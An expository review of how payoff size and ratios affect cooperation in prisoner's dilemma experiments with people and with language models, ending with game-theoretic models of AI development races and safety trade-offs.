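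Solomon and Kaufmann compared money with points among 200 pupils at two schools near Toronto. Each pupil played five rounds against an imaginary partner who either always cooperated or always defected. Over the last four rounds, pupils at one school cooperated 43% of the time when both sides supposedly played for points and 63% when both supposedly played for money. At the other school, the rates were 40% and 61%. Each combination of money and points went to a single classroom, so differences between classes may explain part of the gap. Comparing points with cents also shows little about the effect of raising the stakes from cents to dollars.

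### The sequential game

In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, the second player sees the first player's choice before responding. *The Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma* (Clark and Sefton, 2001) found that the first player's choice influenced cooperation more than anything else studied, but that second movers reciprocated less when it cost them more. *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap* (Yamagishi, Li and colleagues, 2016) cites this as evidence about stakes. By its account, larger stakes had no significant effect on first movers, but second movers repaid cooperation less often.

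*The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Gächter, Lee and Sefton, 2022) describes the change in payoffs differently. It reports that second movers reciprocated significantly less when Clark and Sefton doubled T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. In the matrix of 5, 3, 1 and 0, doubling T alone would raise the temptation index from 0.40 to 0.70 and the normalized gain from 1.0 to 3.5. In Clark and Sefton's game, mutual cooperation also stopped giving the largest joint earnings. The fall in reciprocation is therefore better evidence about temptation than about stakes. It fits the 2022 paper's own experiment, in which 138 online participants each played eight sequential games and reciprocated cooperation less often when defecting gained them more.

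### Three dollars or 300 cents

Another dispute is whether players respond to the value of the payoffs or to the numerals used to express them. In *Cognitive Constraints on How Economic Rewards Affect Cooperation* (2009), Ellen Furlong and John Opfer changed the reward for mutual cooperation from $3 to 300¢, with matching changes to the other payoffs. The sums were the same, but cooperation rose from less than 10% to around 30%. Raising the reward from 3¢ to 300¢ also increased cooperation, while raising it from 3¢ to $3 did not. Furlong and Opfer concluded that players compare the numerals and ignore their economic value.

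Furlong and Opfer explained this by the way people perceive numbers. If the mind represents numbers logarithmically, 3 and 5 feel like 1.10 and 1.61, so the reward is 68% of the temptation. But 300 and 500 feel like 5.70 and 6.21, so the reward is 92% of the temptation, and defecting seems to offer little extra. They reported that logarithmic values predicted 97% of the variation in cooperation. However, they had only four payoff matrices, and four averages are easy to fit closely.

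The explanation also depends on players dividing one perceived number by another. If players subtract instead, the gap between reward and temptation is 0.51 in both dollars and cents, because the difference between two logarithms depends only on the ratio of the original numbers. Logarithmic perception would then predict no change.

Kagel and Schley (2013), in *How economic rewards affect cooperation reconsidered*, point out that the same reasoning gives the opposite prediction if players compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection. On a logarithmic scale, 300 cents feels only 24% larger than 100 cents, but 3 dollars feels infinitely larger than 1 dollar because the logarithm of 1 is zero. Players should then find mutual cooperation more attractive when payoffs are in dollars. They also cite research in which a difference between television sets' quality scores seemed larger on a 1,000-point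 scale than on a 10-point scale, which suggests that larger numerals make people more sensitive to differences.

The original experiments used pretend money, which is an important limitation. Participants played 80 rounds of a game they knew as "Rock/Paper/Scissors" against a partner or computer that cooperated first and then copied their previous move. Nobody told them about this strategy.

Kagel and Schley first tested the effect with standard economics procedures. Participants played each other for real money, with a 75% chance of another round. Mutual cooperation earned either 3 or 300 points, worth 10.5 cents in both cases. Kagel and Schley then repeated the experiment with the original software and procedure, paying about half the participants.

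| Experiment | Participants | Cooperation with large numerals ("cents") | Cooperation with small numerals ("dollars") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual economic procedure, paid | 114 | 57.8% | 65.4% |
| Original procedure, paid | 47 | 64% | 56% |
| Original procedure, unpaid | 52 | 42% | 33% |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and the one in the largest experiment is in the opposite direction to Furlong and Opfer's. The repetitions of the original procedure are less conclusive. Both differences are in the direction Furlong and Opfer reported, and the published p-values imply margins of error of very roughly 20 points for paid participants and 15 for unpaid ones, so an effect of 20 points is still possible. Paid participants cooperated significantly more than unpaid ones, but the two groups were recruited from different departments' volunteer lists, so payment may not be the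 only reason.

Furlong and Opfer (2013), in *Cooperation Decreases with Development of Number Sense*, found the numeral effect again in 48 adults and about twice as many children. It was somewhat larger in eight- and nine-year-olds than in adults. They had predicted this because young children are more likely to place numbers on a logarithmic scale. But in a separate task, a linear scale fitted the reaction times of 77% of the adults better than a logarithmic one. The adults still cooperated considerably more when the numerals were large, so their behaviour needs another explanation.

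These participants also played for pretend money. An imaginary $300 is no larger a stake than an imaginary 3¢, so Furlong and Opfer's finding that economic value had no effect doesn't show how people respond to real stakes. Kagel and Schley paid real money but deliberately kept its value constant. Both teams therefore tested how people respond to the way amounts are written. The usual-procedure experiment suggests that large numerals matter little when people play each other for money.

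### The same person at several stakes

Most of the recent experiments on real stakes have used other games, especially the ultimatum game. In a review cited by Yamagishi and colleagues, Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth concluded that larger incentives usually have little effect on average behaviour in games but tend to reduce the variation between people. Han and colleagues describe the human evidence similarly and add that contributions in public goods games change little. In a single choice between cooperating and defecting, however, the variance depends entirely on the cooperation rate, so it cannot fall while the rate stays the same.

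Nearly all these experiments were between-subject. Yamagishi and colleagues instead had the same people play a prisoner's dilemma at several stakes. Their first study recruited 479 non-student residents of suburban Tokyo aged 20 to 59. In each game, participants received 300, 800 or 1,500 yen (about $2.50, $6.70 or $12.50) and either kept it or gave it to a partner, who received double.

If the initial sum is E, the payoffs are T = 3E, R = 2E, P = E and S = 0. The normalized gain and the normalized loss are therefore both 1 at every stake. Giving costs the player E and adds 2E to the partner's payoff, whatever the partner does.

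Each participant played nine games with different partners. They played at all three stakes in each of three roles: choosing at the same time as the partner, moving first, and moving second. As second movers, they decided what to do if the first mover gave and what to do if the first mover kept the money.

In their text, Yamagishi and colleagues report the rates for the smallest stake, 300 yen, and how many of the people who kept 1,500 yen gave 300. These figures imply a minimum cooperation rate at 1,500 yen. In simultaneous play, 15.4% of all participants kept 300 yen, compared with 25.4% of those who kept 1,500. Even if everyone who kept 300 yen also kept 1,500, the people who kept 1,500 would make up only 15.4 / 25.4, or 61%, of the sample, so at least 39% gave it.

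| Role | Gave 300 yen | Share of those keeping 1,500 yen who gave 300 | Implied minimum giving 1,500 yen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing at the same time | 84.6% | 74.6% | 39% |
| Moving first | 90.8% | 83.6% | 44% |
| Moving second, after the partner gave | 81.8% | 59.9% | 55% |

Stake size had a highly significant effect in all three roles, but it had little effect on second movers whose partner had kept the money, because the overwhelming majority kept theirs too.

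The participants always faced the stakes in ascending order, and they played all the simultaneous games before the sequential ones. Cooperation might therefore have fallen partly because people grew less generous from game to game, as they did in Gächter and colleagues' within-subject experiments. Yamagishi and colleagues removed this problem in a second study, in which 162 students played 30 simultaneous games, ten each at 100, 200 and 400 yen. The stakes came in random order, and the students had a new partner every time and learned no results between games. Stake size again had a strong effect.

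The two studies together suggest that people responded to how a stake compared with the others. The students played for much less than people in the first study, so they should have cooperated more if only the absolute amount mattered. But they cooperated 45% of the time on average, compared with 47% for the 48 people in the first study who were under 25. The comparison is rough, with a margin of error of about 11 points, and students may differ from other people their age.

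### Moral bargains

Yamagishi and colleagues considered two explanations. The first, "testing the waters", is that people cooperate when little is at stake to see whether they can start a rewarding relationship, or because they expect others to cooperate in small games too. But these participants changed partners after every game, so starting small could not build trust with a lasting partner. Expectations about the partner cannot fully explain the results either, because second movers also cooperated less as the stakes rose, even though a second mover whose partner has already given the money runs no risk of exploitation.

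The preferred explanation is that some people are "moral bargain hunters", who like to think of themselves as moral and treat a cooperative act as evidence that they are. Someone who sees only a game for 1,000 yen has no obvious way to judge whether cooperating is an expensive way to feel moral. Someone who sees games for 300, 800 and 1,500 yen can compare them and cooperate where it costs least.

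Bargain hunting differs from attaching a fixed moral worth to cooperation. A person who values cooperating at 500 yen would give when the stake was 300 yen and keep the money when it was 800, even if they saw only one of those games. They would also give at every stake in the students' experiment, where the most they could give was 400 yen. A bargain hunter's limit moves with the range on offer, which is why stakes could have such a strong effect even when the sums were this small. Yamagishi and colleagues also suggest that between-subject experiments find weaker effects because guilt may grow with the amount of money. A player who sees only one game would then weigh a small gain against a little guilt, or a large gain against a lot.

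Their third study tested whether small stakes raise cooperation or large ones lower it. In it, 434 people from the first study played once with 1,000 yen and could give any part of it in steps of 100. They gave 31.9% on average, which was fairly close to cooperation at 1,500 yen in the first study and much lower than at 300 and 800 yen. Many of the 151 people who gave nothing had cooperated in the first study, where they could compare stakes: 71.5% did at 300 yen, 49.0% at 800 and 24.5% at 1,500. The 40 people who gave everything had cooperated at similar rates at all three stakes (90.0%, 90.0% and 82.5%).

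Yamagishi and colleagues conclude that the small stakes led people to cooperate who would not normally do so. As further support, they report that the amount people gave in the single game correlated more strongly, across the two studies, with their choices at 1,500 yen (0.49) than at 300 yen (0.29). People therefore seem to have approached the largest stake much as they approached the single game.

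But the single game is a doubtful benchmark. Yamagishi and colleagues advise caution because people could give part of the money in this game but had to give all or nothing in the first study. More than half of the 434 gave an intermediate amount. In Martínez-Martínez and Normann's repeated games, people cooperated much less when they could cooperate partially, so an all-or-nothing game for 1,000 yen might have produced a cooperation rate well above 31.9%. The correlations are also weaker evidence than they appear, because about 85% of people made the same choice at 300 yen, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything else.

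The experiments also lack the most informative comparison, in which separate groups each play one game, some for 300 yen and others for 1,500. Temptation strongly affected choices when Gächter and colleagues showed each person several games, but it had no average effect when each person saw only one. Stakes could likewise matter only when people see several games, as the moral bargain account predicts, but a single benchmark at 1,000 yen is not enough to establish this.

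Yamagishi and colleagues acknowledge that seeing several stakes may have led participants to realise that the researchers were studying their behaviour, and so to think more about appearing moral. In their view, whether this makes the effect an artefact depends on whether people care about being moral in ordinary life, and they believe many do. But they had no evidence that the people who cooperated only at low stakes were those who cared about their image. They also suggest that the effect may vary between cultures.

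### Television games

Game shows offer much larger sums. In the American show *Friend or Foe*, as in *Golden Balls*, two contestants could share a jackpot or try to take it all. The jackpot varied, but the ratios between the payoffs did not. *Social Learning and Coordination in High-Stakes Games* (Oberholzer-Gee, Waldfogel and White, 2003) found that cooperation in *Friend or Foe* stayed the same from $200 to more than $10,000. *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) found that 73.4% of *Golden Balls* contestants cooperated for jackpots of up to £500, compared with about 45% for medium and large ones. It could not reject the hypothesis that cooperation stays level above £1,500. The results may differ because contestants in *Friend or Foe* built up the jackpot by answering trivia questions, while jackpots in *Golden Balls* depended mainly on chance. People who answer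 trivia questions well may also differ in how readily they cooperate.

Van den Assem and colleagues suggest that contestants treated a few hundred pounds as "big peanuts", a substantial sum that looks trivial beside the other amounts in the show. If the money seems trivial, a contestant may as well look generous on television. To test this, they used the largest jackpot each pair could have won, which the host always announced. In the earliest episodes, doubling this maximum while the actual jackpot stayed the same raised the probability of cooperating by more than 12 percentage points. The effect faded in later episodes, perhaps because contestants had watched the show and knew what jackpots to expect. Burton-Chellew and West (2012), in *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma*, also found less cooperation when the jackpot was larger, both in absolute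 terms and relative to the maximum. They analysed 143 episodes of the same show, so the two studies are not independent.

The peanuts effect resembles moral bargain hunting, since in both cases people cooperate more when a sum is small compared with others they have in mind. But a contestant makes only one decision, so people can make this comparison without a researcher giving them several games.

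### Stakes far above income

In Yamagishi and colleagues' experiments, the stakes each participant faced differed by at most a factor of five, and the largest stake was worth about $12.50. *Golden Balls* covers a much wider range, from £2.85 to £100,150. About half the jackpots exceeded three months of median British earnings, and 21% of contestants played for more than a year's. The show provides the best evidence here on sums that could noticeably change a person's finances. But those 21% are about 120 people, and a simple calculation gives their cooperation rate a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

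Data from the show also lead to conflicting predictions about larger sums. In one of van den Assem and colleagues' regressions, a tenfold increase in the jackpot lowers the probability of cooperating by about 10 percentage points for their reference contestant. Extending that line from £100,000 to £100 million predicts a further fall of about 30 points, while extending the flat part of the relationship above £1,500 predicts none. The data include no jackpots large enough to test which is right.

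Experiments in poorer countries can offer stakes that are large relative to income, but most have used games other than the prisoner's dilemma. In an ultimatum game experiment in India, the sum to divide ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees, and the largest sum was slightly more than a year's average income in the area. The share that proposers offered fell steadily as the sum grew. However, *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?* notes that the experimenters had told proposers that the rational choice was to make the lowest possible offer. Responders also rejected fewer offers at high stakes, so proposers who expected this had a selfish reason to offer less. That reason doesn't exist in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where nobody can reject the outcome.

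All these stakes are also windfalls. A *Golden Balls* contestant who splits against a stealer wins nothing but keeps their savings and job. The experiments cannot show how people choose when being exploited would ruin them, or when they are deciding for a company.

Experiments with money don't settle how people behave when something else is at stake. Yamagishi and colleagues imagine people who can pay a small sum to save a mouse, a larger one to save a dog and a still larger one to save a human being. They doubt that many people would save the mouse because it is cheap and then let the person die because the price is high. They expect the bargain-hunting effect to disappear when a human life depends on the choice, but they did not test this.

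## Language models playing the same game at different payoff scales

Experiments with people can rarely raise the stakes very far, because someone has to pay the participants. With large language models, researchers only need to change the numbers in the prompt. Han and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, and the study cost less than $160. Nobody won or lost anything, so the experiment tests how models respond to the size of the numbers, which may differ from how they would respond to real stakes.

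### Five models at ten scales

Five models each played 2,000 ten-round games against a copy of themselves. The prompt was based on the story of the two accomplices and gave the outcomes as penalties. At scale 1, a lone defector receives a penalty of 0, two cooperators receive 2 each, two defectors receive 6 each, and an exploited cooperator receives 10. Treating these as negative payoffs, adding 10 to each and halving the results gives 5, 4, 2 and 0. The K-index is therefore 0.40, the normalized gain 0.5 and the normalized loss 1.0 at every scale. Changing the scale should have no effect on a player who cares only about the stated penalties.

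The models played in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic, with 40 games for each combination of model, language and payoff scale. Half the players had the line "You are cooperative" in their prompt and half had "You are selfish". No player saw its opponent's line. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

| Scale | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 Nano | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Qwen3 235B | Grok 4.20 |
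|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 41% | 44% | 79% | 48% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 38% | 54% | 69% | 49% | 44% |
| 0.25 | 37% | 64% | 87% | 46% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 60% | 80% | 43% | 63% |
| 1 | 45% | 58% | 77% | 42% | 81% |
| 2 | 44% | 64% | 71% | 43% | 91% |
| 5 | 42% | 68% | 70% | 42% | 86% |
| 10 | 44% | 63% | 75% | 42% | 88% |
| 100 | 41% | 66% | 73% | 40% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 65% | 68% | 41% | 87% |
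| Highest minus lowest, in points | 8.1 | 24.3 | 19.0 | 9.5 | 63.6 |

Chance alone would produce some gap between a model's highest and lowest rates, so Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels 10,000 times to see how large that gap would be. The observed gap was significant for all five models (p = 0.0019 for Claude and 0.0001 for the others). None of them is scale invariant, although Claude and Qwen depart from invariance only slightly.

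The effect of scale on cooperation also differed between models. GPT and Grok cooperated more at most of the larger scales, while Qwen cooperated slightly less. Gemini cooperated most at scale 0.25 and Claude at scale 1. Grok's cooperation rate fell to 65% at scale 100 and returned to 87% at 1,000, which is hard to explain as a steady response to higher stakes.

Averaging the five models hides much of this variation. The average ranges from 48% at scale 0.01 to 63% at 0.25, a gap of 15 points, while the gaps for individual models average 25 points. Much of the effect of scale on the average comes from Grok. Without Grok, the average varies only between 53% and 59%, and scale has no significant overall effect in an analysis of the average rates for each model, language and scale. The effect is still significant in a more sensitive analysis of individual games.

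Differences between models explain 45% of the variation in those average rates, far more than the 6% explained by scale. A further 18% comes from models responding differently to scale. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) also reports large differences between models. Across 25 models and 38 games, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. It fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across four generations of OpenAI's models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across generations of Google's.

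### The first move

In four of the five models, scale had a larger effect on the first move than on later ones. Grok's cooperation rate varied by 76 percentage points across scales in the first round and by 62 in rounds two to ten. In the first round a model has seen only the prompt, so differences between scales in that round cannot come from its partner's behaviour. The comparison between first and later rounds is rough because the first-round rates are based on fewer decisions and so vary more by chance.

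An unusual first move can also affect the rest of the game, because the models tended to repeat their previous moves. Han and colleagues estimate that Grok's cooperation rate rose by 69 percentage points if it had cooperated in the previous round, compared with 19 points if its partner had. Every model responded more to its own last move than to its partner's, though for Claude the difference was small. Qwen cooperated somewhat less after its partner had cooperated. The thresholds for repeated games are based on the assumption that defecting in one round loses the partner's cooperation in the next, so they may describe these players poorly.

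The results also don't fit the theory of noisy choice, which predicts that selfish players cooperate less at higher stakes. Han and colleagues calculated a similar effect for an imaginary population whose members copy more successful strategies, and do so more reliably when payoffs are larger. The share of that population that always defects rises from 27% at scale 0.01 to 100% at scale 100. Among the language models, the share of play that most resembled constant defection fell from 44% at the smallest scale to 28% at the largest, mainly because of GPT and Grok.

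### Personas that reverse

The next table shows how much more often players cooperated when the prompt called them cooperative than when it called them selfish. A negative number means the "selfish" players cooperated more.

| Model | Scale 0.01 | Scale 0.1 | Range at scales from 0.25 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −21 points | −23 | +16 to +28 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −17 | −10 | −5 to +10 |
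| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −34 | −58 | +12 to +31 |
| Qwen3 235B | −90 | −92 | −81 to −57 |
| Grok 4.20 | −45 | −43 | −52 to −17 |

For Claude and Gemini, the effect reverses between payoff scales of 0.1 and 0.25. At 0.1 and below, no payoff in the matrix is larger than 1. The reversal can be invisible in the average cooperation rate. Claude's average was 38% at 0.1 and 37% at 0.25, but the rate for "cooperative" players rose from about 26% to 47% while the rate for "selfish" players fell from about 50% to 27%.

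Qwen and Grok reversed the instruction at every scale. Han and colleagues think the crime story is the most likely reason, since a "cooperative" prisoner could help either an accomplice or the police. If so, some of what the study counts as defection reflects a different reading of the word "cooperative". A sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, showed no reversal, and its cooperation varied by just 7 points across the scales. Han and colleagues report it separately because its provider offered it only as a preview.

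Other prompts have produced the expected effect. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), four models generated aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies cooperated less than 3% of the time against its cooperative ones, while two of its cooperative strategies always cooperated with each other. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, these rates were 63% and almost 100%. The reversals may therefore depend on the wording of the prompt or on the models tested.

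### Languages and a contradictory instruction

The effect of scale also depends on the language of the prompt. In English, Grok's cooperation rate rose from 14% at the smallest scale to 100% at the largest, but in Chinese it rose only from 39% to 66%. Claude's rose from 35% to 46% in English but fell from 65% to 40% in French.

Some differences between languages may come from a contradiction in the prompts. The Arabic and Chinese versions list the outcomes as penalties but tell the model to maximise its reward. The numbers form a prisoner's dilemma under either reading, but cooperation and defection swap. If the numbers are penalties, Option A is defection. If they are rewards, Option B is defection, because it earns 10 instead of 6 against a player who chooses A, and 2 instead of 0 against one who chooses B. A model that chose B to maximise its reward would therefore count as cooperating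 under the penalty reading.

Han and colleagues took their prompts from an earlier project, FAIRGAME, and kept the fault so that their study would match the published version. They therefore don't attribute differences between languages to language alone. The wording is the same at every payoff scale, so comparisons between scales within one language remain valid, though a confusing instruction could affect how a model responds to large or small numbers.

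### The earlier studies

Han's group had already run simpler versions of the experiment. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) used three payoff scales, and *More at Stake* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) added three languages.

| | *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours* | *More at Stake* | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scales | 0.1, 1 and 10 | 0.1, 1 and 10 | Ten, from 0.01 to 1,000 |
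| Models | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large | The same three | Five newer models, plus a sixth reported separately |
| Languages | English and Vietnamese | Those two plus French, Arabic and Chinese | The same five |
| Games | 40 per setting | 1,800 | 10,000 with the five main models |
| Meaning of the numbers | Labelled as rewards, with results reported as penalties | Penalties | Penalties |

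The 2025 paper defines its matrix inconsistently. It labels the payoffs as rewards, with T = 10, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 0, twice the values in the running matrix of 5, 3, 1 and 0. But it calls Option A defection, which is correct only if the numbers are penalties. Since the paper reports total penalties, the models probably played the penalty version. The paper also prints the matrix for scale 0.1 with two cells swapped, which would remove the dilemma. This may only be a printing error, because *More at Stake* gives the correct matrix.

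After adjusting for scale, total penalties in the 2025 study were higher at scale 0.1 than at scales 1 and 10, which differed little from each other. Huynh and colleagues interpreted this as more defection at low stakes. As the penalties shrank, GPT-4o became more selfish and Mistral Large less so, while Claude showed no clear pattern. They suspected that Claude sometimes maximised its penalties by mistake when it played in Vietnamese at scale 0.1.

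*More at Stake* concludes that models become more cooperative as stakes rise, but the evidence is weak. The association between scale and type of strategy was very small (a Cramér's V of 0.065, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one), and the tests treated the two players in each game as independent. One result reported as p < 0.001 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02. Han and colleagues kept whole games together in their main tests. They also used more payoff scales, which showed that newer models respond in different directions.

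*More at Stake* also found that play in Arabic and Chinese more often resembled always cooperating or always defecting (60–61% of the time, compared with 45–51% in the other languages). It attributed such differences to "linguistic-cultural priming". Arabic and Chinese are also the two languages with the contradictory instruction in the later study. If the earlier prompts had the same fault, that could explain the difference, rather than culture. However, *More at Stake* states that native speakers checked that every prompt described lower penalties as better.

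### Changing the ratios instead

Huynh and colleagues also ran a public goods game, in which changing the multiplier changes the payoff ratios. Three copies of a model each decided whether to contribute 10 points, with a multiplier of 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9, corresponding to K-indices of about 0.07, 0.60 and 0.97. Cooperation generally rose with the multiplier in all three models and both languages, as it does with K in studies of people.

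A higher multiplier also increases the amount the players can gain. If everyone contributes, each gains 1 point at the lowest multiplier and 19 at the highest, so the game doesn't separate the effect of ratios from the effect of amounts. Each condition also had at most ten runs per model. Han and colleagues' experiment isolates the effect of amounts, but no comparable experiment covered here isolates the effect of a single ratio in the prisoner's dilemma.

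Older evidence is consistent with this. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023), by Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari, compared several two-player games set in different stories. GPT-4 defected less as cooperation became more rewarding, but the story also affected its choices. Because the games had different structures, this is only indirect evidence about ratios within a prisoner's dilemma.

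### Numbers without stakes

The models receive no payment, so multiplying their payoffs is closer to Furlong and Opfer's comparison of $3 with 300¢ than to raising real stakes. Another problem is that *More at Stake* describes the penalties as years in prison. If a model interprets them that way, the penalties for mutual cooperation and mutual defection at scale 1,000 are 2,000 and 6,000 years, a difference that would mean nothing to a human prisoner.

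Han and colleagues suggest several possible causes. The story and persona stay the same while the numbers change, so the balance between the framing and the numbers may shift. Models may also process fractions differently from whole numbers, or have learned from human writing that large numbers signal importance. Differences in how companies train their models could contribute too. In a small check with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, adding a decimal place without changing the values changed cooperation by about one point, while raising the scale from 0.1 to 1 changed it by almost ten. The number of decimal places is therefore unlikely to explain the effect in that model. Han and colleagues propose a version of the game that ranks the outcomes from best to worst instead of giving numbers.

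Claude Haiku, GPT Nano and Gemini Flash-Lite are small, inexpensive models, and the version of Grok tested does not reason before answering. One model produced about 80,000 tokens (words or parts of words) over 40,000 decisions, or about two per decision, which is enough to name an option but not to work through the game. A stronger model that reasoned first might notice that the common factor makes no difference. Each model played only copies of itself, so the results don't show what happens when different models play each other.

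These experiments test AI agents as players and are not evidence about the companies that build them. Grok's answers to a story about prisoners don't show how its developer, xAI, would act if the market for AI grew tenfold. People at xAI would make that decision, with real money and risks to consider.

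## Models of AI races and concern for the rival's gain

A company or government developing AI may want to stay ahead of its rival as well as do well itself. A simple way to represent this is to subtract part of the rival's payoff from the player's own:

utility = own payoff − k × rival's payoff

When k is 0, the player ignores the rival's payoff, and when k is 1, it cares only about its lead over the rival. A negative k would represent the concern for others that leads some people to cooperate.

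### How rivalry changes the payoff ratios

If both players do the same thing, they receive the same payoff, so R and P shrink to (1 − k)R and (1 − k)P. A lone defector's payoff becomes T − kS, and the exploited cooperator's becomes S − kT. The gap between R and P therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − k, while the gap between T and S grows by a factor of 1 + k:

new K = K × (1 − k) / (1 + k)

The table shows the effect on the matrix with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The last two columns give the lowest probability of another round at which mutual cooperation is an equilibrium and the lowest at which it is risk-dominant.

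| k | T, R, P, S | K | g | l | Equilibrium threshold | Risk-dominance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 5, 2.25, 0.75, −1.25 | 0.24 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 5, 1.5, 0.5, −2.5 | 0.13 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 5, 0, 0, −5 | 0 | Undefined | Undefined | None | None |

A moderate concern for the rival's gain can thus turn a mild conflict into a severe one. But stake size still does not matter, because multiplying every payoff by ten also multiplies these utilities by ten. It would matter if k rose with the stakes, for instance if a small lead were harmless but a large one threatened the rival's survival.

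*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses the same function for competing economies, with AI capability as the payoff, and describes the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. Under this function, the race is a dilemma only if k is above 1 or if racing has some further drawback that the function leaves out, such as the risk of losing control of AI. An economy that pauses alone loses capability, which lowers its utility even if k is 0. If both pause and each gives up one unit of capability, each loses 1 − k in utility, so when k is below 1, both would rather race together than pause together.

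### Why states might care about relative gains

International relations scholars have long disagreed about how much states care about each other's gains. Joseph Grieco, in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), argued that they care a great deal. No world government protects them, so a partner that gains more from an agreement today may use its extra strength against them later. His formula subtracts a multiple of the gap between the two payoffs:

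utility = own payoff − sensitivity × (rival's payoff − own payoff)

A sensitivity of 1 leads to the same choices as a k of 0.5. In general, K is divided by 1 + 2 × sensitivity, so it shrinks as sensitivity rises but never reaches zero.

Duncan Snidal replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that this obstacle weakens quickly when there are more than two states, because two states that cooperate both gain on everyone else. If each state subtracts k times the average payoff of all the others from its own, any one partner has less weight in that average as the number of states grows. When k is 1, so that states care only about their average lead, K in the running matrix is 0 with two states, 0.13 with three and 0.24 with five. This assumes that a state gives all the others equal weight. A government that compares itself with a single rival is still in the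 two-player case.

In the model in Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), states care only about what they receive themselves, but a state that gains more may be able to attack the other. They can sustain cooperation if war would bring very large losses, but not if the losses would be small enough for the stronger state to gain by attacking. In this view, concern for relative gains arises because a rival could use its advantage to do harm. For AI, the question is whether a lead would let one company drive another out of the market, or one state disarm another.

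### Enmity and capability gaps

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

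Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the teams' "enmity". If e is 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety level slightly, by ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth e times the safety level. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/n. The benefit and the cost balance when:

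safety level = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

If the teams know each other's capabilities, safety depends on the gap between the best two. To overtake the leader, the second team must set its safety level below the leader's by at least the size of the gap. Doing so is not worthwhile if the leader's safety level is at most the gap divided by the level of enmity. With a gap of 0.2, the leader therefore chooses a safety level of 0.2 when enmity is 1 and 0.4 when enmity is 0.5.

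The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to a race with a μ of 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk, no capabilities known | Disaster risk, each team knows only its own | Disaster risk, all capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Greater enmity makes the race more dangerous in every column. The race is safest when no team knows any capabilities, but more information does not always add to the danger. At an enmity of 0.5, the risk is higher when each team knows only its own capability than when every team knows all capabilities. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and no information, each team has an expected utility of 0.25, but each would have 0.5 if both took full precautions. The race therefore resembles a prisoner's dilemma, although the teams choose from a range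 of safety levels.

Setting a win to 1 and a disaster to 0 hides the size of the prize inside e. On any other scale:

e = (value of winning − value of a rival's win) / (value of winning − value of a disaster)

Suppose winning is worth 10, a rival's win 5 and a disaster −10. Enmity is then 5/20, or 0.25. If the value of winning rises to 100 and the others stay the same, enmity rises to 95/110, or 0.86, though the teams dislike each other no more. For two teams with a μ of 0.5 and no information, this lowers the safety level from 1 to 0.29. Multiplying all three original values by ten would leave enmity at 0.25.

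### A race for one large prize

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers need a fixed number of steps to reach a final prize. A safe developer takes precautions that reduce its payoff at each step. A hasty one skips them and moves s times as fast, but has a probability p of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has earned. A hasty developer wins the whole prize against a safe one, while two developers of the same type share it.

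When the prize is very large, the income and costs of individual steps hardly matter. If two safe developers earn 1 each per round on average, the payoffs are:

| | Other developer is safe | Other developer is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0 |
| **Hasty** | 2s(1 − p) | s(1 − p) |

The factor s appears because a faster developer finishes in fewer rounds and so earns more per round. Three conditions follow from this matrix:

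- Mutual safety pays more than mutual haste if 1 > s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/s.
- Hurrying against a safe developer stops paying if 1 > 2s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(2s).
- Safety is risk-dominant, or better against a rival equally likely to be safe or hasty, if 1 + 0 > 2s(1 − p) + s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

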